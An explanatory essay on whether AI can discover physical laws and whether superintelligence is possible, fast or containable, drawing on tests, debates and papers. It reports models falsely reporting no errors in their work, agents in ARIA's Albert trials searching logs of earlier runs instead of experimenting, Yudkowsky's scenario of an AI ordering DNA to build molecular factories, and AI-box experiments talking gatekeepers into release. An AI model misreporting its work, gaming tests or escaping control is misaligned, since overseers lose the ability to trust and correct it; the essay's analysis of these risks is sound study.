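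The models did worse in a harder world, where every measurable quantity loses 1% of its value each second, falling to about 55% after a minute. None of the 15 attempts passed. The models almost always predicted the right direction of change but often used ordinary physics to calculate the amount. Zhang marked strictly, failing an attempt for a single wrong prediction. But in at least two-thirds of the attempts that contained an error, the model reviewed its work and reported none. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so these scores may understate what current systems can do.

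The results are evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat the physics they have read. They don't directly test Zahavy's claim, because finding *F* = *mv* is closer to generalising from cases than to inventing a new kind of explanation. Zhang also knew the law when writing the observations and chose ones that pointed to it, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself which of the thousands of known facts were important.

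Shalyt and colleagues think AI lacks this kind of judgement. They wrote that, as of July 2026, no AI system had made a discovery in physics by successfully using a new principle or inventing a new mathematical framework. They attribute this to the difficulty of estimating which ideas are worth years of work, not to a lack of creativity, since a system can generate any number of new ideas. Physicists rarely write down how they make these estimates, so a model has little to learn from. Checking every idea instead would be slow. In a case reported by Sky News Arabia, ChatGPT and Claude chose a topic in high-energy physics and drafted a paper within hours, but people then needed weeks to check it.

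### Albert's experiments

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, tested whether AI can find laws by doing its own experiments. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes a system called Albert, which gives a language model several roles. An Explorer makes initial observations. A Theorist then suggests hypotheses and experiments, a Director picks one to test, and a Technician carries it out. This cycle repeats until the Director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

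Albert worked in five simulated worlds. Each had three to six instruments and about five hidden rules, all very different from those on Earth. ARIA has kept the rules secret to keep them out of training data. Rowstron and Chadha counted only rules that Albert got completely right, and deducted nothing for false ones.

| World | Rules found with GPT-5.5 | Rules found with Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
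| causal relationships | all but one | all |
| chemistry | all 5 | 2 |
| ecology | at most 3 of 5 | at most 3 of 5 |
| physics | at most 3 of 5 | at most 3 of 5 |
| genetics | at most 3 of 5 | at most 3 of 5 |

In ecology, physics and genetics, there were rules that no model found. The table gives the best of three runs, which overstates how well a model does in a typical run. A model with a one-in-three chance of finding every rule in a given run would do so in at least one of three runs about 70% of the time. Even so, scores had risen considerably in the six months before the report came out in June 2026.

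Leaks were a problem here too. In early trials, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments, so Rowstron and Chadha had to isolate each run.

In a separate engineering task, Albert adjusted 40 ingredients to make the best possible alloy. Testing every combination of a high and a low amount of each would take 2⁴⁰ experiments, or about a trillion. The measurements were noisy, and every experiment after the first 15 lowered the score. When Albert could write its own analysis programs, it used about 35 experiments on average with GPT-5.4 and 159 with Gemini 3.1. The Gemini version made better alloys but lost more points for the extra experiments. Letting GPT-5.4 also keep notes on strategy from earlier runs reduced its average to 22.5.

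Overall, the extra tools made surprisingly little difference to the scores. A program could help Albert choose its next experiment, but some models wrote programs so demanding that they ran out of time or memory. This finding comes from adjusting a recipe, so it does not show whether the same tools would help Albert discover laws.

### Old data and new questions

A scientist who can do experiments can choose the ones that best separate the remaining hypotheses. A reasoner limited to existing records may be unable to choose between them, because the hypotheses may agree on everything in the records, as with the falling apple. For example, if two quantities always rise together, one may cause the other or something else may cause both. More records of the same kind will not settle this, but changing one quantity and watching the other often will.

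Zhang's test and Hassabis's version of the Einstein test both measure how much a system can get out of existing evidence. A system may fail because the evidence was inadequate, although Einstein had enough to arrive at general relativity. Albert's test also measures whether a system can choose useful experiments. But its instruments already measured quantities that mattered, and its worlds had only a handful of rules. In real research, somebody has to decide what to measure and build a device to measure it.

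AI systems have begun to run real experiments within such limits. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* describes a laboratory at Yale where Claude controls laser pulses aimed at a rubidium atom and collects the data. It can do a week of human work in a night. The physicists built the apparatus and decided what Claude could change.

Some questions, such as those about quantum gravity, need measurements that nobody can yet make. On November 25, 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran released an 83-page paper proposing an approach to quantum gravity, written with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra. According to IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026), the approach gives finite answers where such calculations normally produce infinities, and it recovers Einstein's equations at low energies. Other physicists disagree about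 its value, and one called it a "publicity stunt".

Even if the mathematics is correct, these checks only compare the theory with other theories. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that physicists already have several candidates, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but no experimental evidence favouring any one of them. A direct test would need particle collisions with about 10¹⁵ times the energy of those at the Large Hadron Collider, although indirect evidence might turn up sooner. General relativity was easier to test because astronomers needed only a solar eclipse. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that if AI systems pass historical tests and find the laws of artificial worlds but still cannot produce a comparable theory of the real world, the obstacle may be physics itself.

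## Which arguments about superintelligence depend on these answers?

Writers who expect superintelligence often make four claims together: that machines can surpass people, that AI research by AI can speed itself up, that a superintelligence could quickly gain new physical technology, and that nobody could predict or contain its behaviour. The claims depend on different assumptions. For example, a proof that brains are hypercomputers would undermine the claim that machines can surpass people, but evidence that experiments are slow would not.

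| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Machines can surpass people | Human intellectual work is computable and tractable, and the best humans are well below the limit of what is possible |
| AI research by AI can speed itself up | Each improvement makes enough further improvement possible, and research rarely has to wait for computers or experiments |
| A superintelligence could quickly gain new physical technology | Existing data and good models can replace most new experiments, and somebody or something can build the results quickly |
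| Nobody could predict or contain it | People can neither check this particular system nor restrict what it can do |

None of the four needs a machine that solves the halting problem or learns about the world without data.

### Surpassing people

To surpass people, a machine must be able to do their intellectual work. Nobody has shown that people compute anything a Turing machine cannot, so the machine doesn't have to either. Quantum computers would not make such hypercomputation possible anyway, and Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, call the belief that they would a misconception.

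The brain shows that some physical system can do this work at a practical speed, but not that a computer chip can. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, a WIRED essay, Kelly (2017) objects that the Church–Turing thesis ignores limits on time and memory. Two very different machines may be able to run the same programs, but one may be far too slow. Kelly concludes that only something like living brain tissue could think in a very human-like way.

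The point about speed is correct. If the brain relied on quantum computation, for example, an ordinary computer might need exponentially longer for the same work. But there is no good evidence that it does, and a machine can surpass people without thinking as they do. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) cites an estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly as many as Frontier, the most powerful supercomputer of 2023. Such estimates are very rough, but they do not suggest that computers are unable to match the brain's speed.

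### Pinker and Aaronson

The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that "superintelligence" describes anything. In an exchange that Aaronson (2022) published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Pinker defines intelligence as roughly the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team that wants to win may be stupid for one that wants to lose. Pinker infers that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, so engineers will build better and better gadgets but never an all-purpose superintelligence.

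Aaronson, a computer scientist, says he has no principled definition of superintelligence, but he offers the example of a program that says whatever Einstein would have said and thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Einstein took about ten years, and a thousandth of that is under four days. Aaronson then adds fast copies of other scientists and artists, including Pinker, and argues that together they would soon dominate intellectual life.

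Pinker replied that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra bit in a theory's description doubles the number of candidates, a search a thousand times faster can cover theories only ten bits longer. But Aaronson pointed out that the simulated Einstein would already have the real one's talent for finding shortcuts. Einstein did not search through all possible theories, so speeding him up would help a great deal.

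In a second exchange, which Aaronson published as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. He argued that anyone can imagine flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength together, but no single physiology produces them all, and taking more steroids would not change that. Aaronson answered that an idea can be coherent without being physically possible. People would recognise a perpetual motion machine, for example, although physics rules it out. He said he knew of no law that rules out superintelligence. He added that the width of the birth canal and the body's energy supply limited the human brain, and that evolution did not shape it for advanced mathematics.

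Aaronson also imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic asking why anyone would expect one device to play music, keep a calendar, send messages and do difficult calculations. Pinker's argument counts against treating intelligence as a single substance that engineers can add more of. But a system could far exceed people in nearly all intellectual work without any such substance, by combining a thousand specialised programs.

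Pinker used driving as an example of how hard a single task can be. In 2022 he thought machines were years, if not decades, from surpassing people at it. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Waymo found that its driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. The cars still make strange mistakes, and California barred them from freeways in November 2026 after several entered a construction closure.

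### Wiedermann's computability argument

In 2012 the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann used computability theory to argue against superintelligence. He assumed that minds interact with their surroundings, evolve, and have no fixed stopping time. He modelled them as a Turing machine that keeps receiving input and can consult an advice string, as in the discussion of neural networks with exact weights.

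Such a machine can solve the halting problem. For each program length, the advice specifies the program of that length that runs longest before stopping. The machine runs that program to the end and counts the steps. Any program of the same length that is still running after that many steps will run forever.

Wiedermann concluded that minds could compute more than a Turing machine can, but proposed that human-level intelligence is limited to a class of problems that logicians call Σ₂. One example is whether a given program runs forever on at least one input. He argued that faster computers would not take machines beyond this limit, because some of the running times grow faster than any computable function. In the busy beaver problem, the longest-running five-state machine that halts does so after 47,176,870 steps, while a six-state machine can take more than 10²⁸⁷⁹ steps. He therefore expected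 AI to reach the human level but never to solve problems that people cannot solve even in principle.

Davis's criticism of networks with exact weights also applies to the advice, since something must already have worked out the answers it contains. Wiedermann accepted that nobody knows a realistic way to obtain them. He also proposed his upper limit without proving it. But the biggest problem is his definition of superintelligence. He allowed that future systems would solve the same problems as people, only much faster and more reliably. A machine that did a century's worth of good physics in a week would be a superintelligence in the usual sense, and his argument doesn't rule it out.

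### AI research by AI

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats this as a question about returns on investment, meaning how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

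He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to *k* = 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

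For AI research, suppose that each gain on some measure of ability leads to a further gain *k* times as large. If *k* is 0.5, a gain of 10 points is followed by gains of 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never exceeds 20. If *k* is above 1, each gain is larger than the one before. The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. An AI system might rewrite software in days, but a new chip factory takes years to build, and waiting for one would slow growth as the delayed neutrons did.

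The case for a low *k* is that easy discoveries come first and many search problems require exponentially more computing for each further step. Yudkowsky expects a high *k*, partly because the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and each major advance in human evolution did not take far longer than the last. People also could never use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains. This evidence is indirect, because natural selection may be a poor guide to how hard the next improvement will be for engineers. Computability theory does not settle *k* either.

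Adding researchers is a poor substitute for making each one faster, because many discoveries depend on earlier ones. Yudkowsky gives the example of a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong players. The team played far better than its members could have alone, but Kasparov still won. AI systems might coordinate better, since copies of the same model can share their intermediate work almost instantly.

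### Thought, computers and experiments

Faster thinking helps most in fields where thought is the main constraint, and Yudkowsky's example is pure mathematics. It helps little in particle physics, where researchers have to wait for accelerators, or in astronomy, where telescope time is scarce. He suggests that if a laboratory closes at night so its staff can sleep, its instruments are probably not what limits its progress.

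Suppose a project takes ten months, with six months of thinking and four of waiting for results. Making the thinking a thousand times faster would still leave a project of just over four months, only about two and a half times faster overall. Pinker made this point about the simulated Einstein, writing that data accumulate "at a rate set by the world". If the program had started on New Year's Day 1905 and finished general relativity within a week, it could have explained Mercury's orbit at once. But the next total solar eclipse was on August 30, so it would have had to wait about 650 years of its own thinking time to test the bending of starlight.

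AI research falls between these extremes. Ideas for new designs come from thought, but testing them takes computing power, and large training runs can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. An AI doing this research also needs chips to think, which leaves fewer for the tests. Better thinking could still save computing power by identifying which small tests predict the results of large ones.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, changed his mind about the pace of this research in November 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. That progress is relevant evidence,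 but mathematics is an unusually favourable case because proofs are so easy to check.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and expect AI to have effects only as fast as people and organisations change. AI research could therefore speed up enormously while hospitals and factories change much more slowly. But Patel's forecast for every field requires AI to close most of that gap by 2030.

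### New physical technology

Kelly uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Kelly argues that no amount of thinking about the existing literature could reveal how the human body works or produce a working fusion reactor in a day. Cells take time to grow and age, and even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

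Kelly argues that simulations do not remove the problem, because they run faster than reality only by leaving something out, and researchers must check them against the real thing. That is true, but a simulation can leave out a great deal and still be useful. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead without modelling the planets' weather, and AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure without following each atom as the protein folds. Kelly accepts that AI will significantly accelerate discovery, and objects only to the idea that results will be instant.

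In 2013, Yudkowsky described how an AI system might get results quickly. The system works out how to predict protein structures and emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which promise delivery in 72 hours. It uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories, which then make better computers and other machines. Yudkowsky acknowledged that building new instruments might slow such a system down. But he thought that if protein structure prediction was a purely cognitive problem, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon after it was solved.

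AlphaFold had largely solved the prediction of individual protein structures by 2020, but molecular factories have not followed. This suggests that structure prediction was not the main obstacle, though it does not refute the scenario, which involves a superintelligence rather than a specialised program like AlphaFold. AlphaFold also learned from known structures that had taken biologists decades of laboratory work to determine. Protein designers still have to make and test their candidates.

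Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) makes a more general case for gains from better thinking, using results from a forecasting tournament about world events. The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible and always answering 50% gets 0.5. In the first year, the best forecasters scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. The best forecasters had no special expertise in most of the subjects, but they predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away.

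Sotala also argues that a learner can get feedback from existing records. Chess players improve by predicting a grandmaster's next move in a published game and then looking it up. An AI system could likewise test its predictions about people against recorded conversations, though Sotala expects physics would still need new experiments. These are good reasons to think people have not learned everything they could from their data. But Sotala's conclusion that an AI takeover within days or weeks remains plausible depends largely on there being no known minimum time for one, which is not evidence that such a takeover is likely.

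The new technology therefore depends on information that is already in the records or quick to collect, not on reasoning without data. A better reasoner can need fewer experiments by choosing them well, as ARIA's Albert did when it kept notes from earlier runs, but it cannot complete a two-year trial of a drug's long-term effects in an afternoon.

### Limits that no intelligence removes

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would extend the useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. In the real atmosphere, errors at small scales grow faster, so the gain would be even smaller. Even a forecaster that makes better use of the measurements cannot make up for missing ones.

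Chaos does not make a system uncomputable, and it does not always prevent control. A pilot cannot predict every gust of wind but can correct for each one as it comes. Sotala similarly argues that a superintelligence could not plan for every possibility in advance but could still respond to events better than its opponents, as a strong chess player does.

Some searches are also intractable for any reasoner, such as trying every 128-bit key of a cipher that has no weakness. But an intelligent attacker might avoid the search by finding a flaw in the software or persuading someone to reveal the key. Showing that a goal is out of reach would require ruling out every way of achieving it.

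### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether running that program on that input will harm people. If such a program existed, we could use it to solve the halting problem, which no program can solve. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can do no damage, and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly if T stops on I, so deciding whether it causes harm would also decide whether T stops.

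"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" concludes that total containment is impossible in principle, because a superintelligence could run any program on inputs as complex as the state of the world. The paper's theorem is correct, but it does not show that any particular system is impossible to contain. The proof does not depend on intelligence. A web browser can also run any program, given enough memory, and engineers limit the damage by restricting what those programs can access.

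Alfonseca and colleagues also define containment very strictly. It requires a method that stops the machine whenever its program would cause harm and allows it to run in every other case. A cautious method could instead block everything it cannot show to be safe, though it would also block some harmless actions. The researchers accept that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, though never zero.

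In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues agree that no method can check every AI system, but argue that developers can build systems whose good behaviour they can prove. They assume a "judge", a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If a neural network always stops and every input is *L* bits long, a computer can in principle check all 2ᴸ inputs. Both conditions matter, because a program that always stops could still have infinitely many inputs to check.

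This check is usually intractable. An input of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text, can take around 10³⁰¹ values. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge on each output as it appears and replacing any output it rejects with a harmless one. An agent that repeatedly calls a language model might never finish, so they would also limit the number of steps. The guarantee is then easy to prove, but it depends on the judge being correct, and nobody knows how to write a program that correctly judges the effects of every action on people.

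Fox objects instead that Rice's theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes, not how the program computes it. Fox argues that intelligence depends partly on speed, since few people would call ChatGPT intelligent if it took a year to answer each question. Likewise, a program might write a secret in its memory and erase it before giving a harmless answer, so whether it is contained depends on more than its output. Rice's theorem alone therefore doesn't show that intelligence or containment is undecidable.

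This is a valid objection to Alfonseca and colleagues' argument about recognising intelligence, which does use Rice's theorem. But their proof about harm uses the halting problem directly, and it still holds as long as the first part of the new program does no damage. Fox has not shown that containment is decidable, and suspects that it is not.

The practical worry about containment does not depend on any of these theorems. It arises because people cannot currently read a large network's weights well enough to predict what it will do, or reliably judge plans more sophisticated than their own. These limits do not make containment impossible, because unpredictable behaviour can be harmless. For example, nobody can predict each move of a strong chess program, but one that can only send moves to a screen poses little danger.

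A useful superintelligence would need wider access than that. Even a text channel may be risky, because people can be persuaded. Fox describes five experiments in which Yudkowsky played an AI system and tried to persuade a human "gatekeeper" to release it, using only typed messages, and succeeded in three. Five games with volunteers cannot give a reliable success rate, but they illustrate how a person could be talked into releasing an AI, which a proof about the software would not prevent.

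### Theories built on thought experiments

Critics who doubt that a superintelligence could learn about the world without observing it have accused superintelligence theorists of trying to do the same. Kelly compares the theorists' expectations to a religious belief. *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, a 2015 farewell post on the forum where Yudkowsky published many of his essays, objects that the community treats thought experiments as evidence. In the comments, the post's author says that Einstein's thought experiments helped readers notice problems in the old physics, but that real experiments proved him right.

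The post recommends that AI researchers follow the example of research on asteroid impacts. Scientists built telescopes to find asteroids' orbits, collected meteorites to learn what asteroids were made of, and fired projectiles to see how much damage an impact would do. AI researchers could likewise test how systems represent their goals and which containment methods work.

One commenter replied that nobody can run a randomised trial comparing universes with and without an AI safety organisation. Researchers who insisted on experiments might also neglect important questions that are hard to test. Another argued that people must choose which hypotheses to test, and that this already means judging some more likely than others.

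The replies are right that thought is useful before experiments begin. A thought experiment can show what someone's existing beliefs imply, much as a proof shows what axioms imply. For example, anyone who believes that brains are computable has to accept that a program like Aaronson's fast Einstein is possible in principle. But no thought experiment can measure *k* or show how many laboratory tests a new technology will need, so the criticism is much stronger against confident predictions about speed than against claims about what is possible.

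Yudkowsky partly anticipated this criticism. He proposed that each side state its assumptions about returns on investment as a formal model, so that historical data could rule some out. He suggested human evolution, the growth of computing power and the progress of chess programs as evidence. Developers can now add direct measurements of how much AI speeds up their own research.
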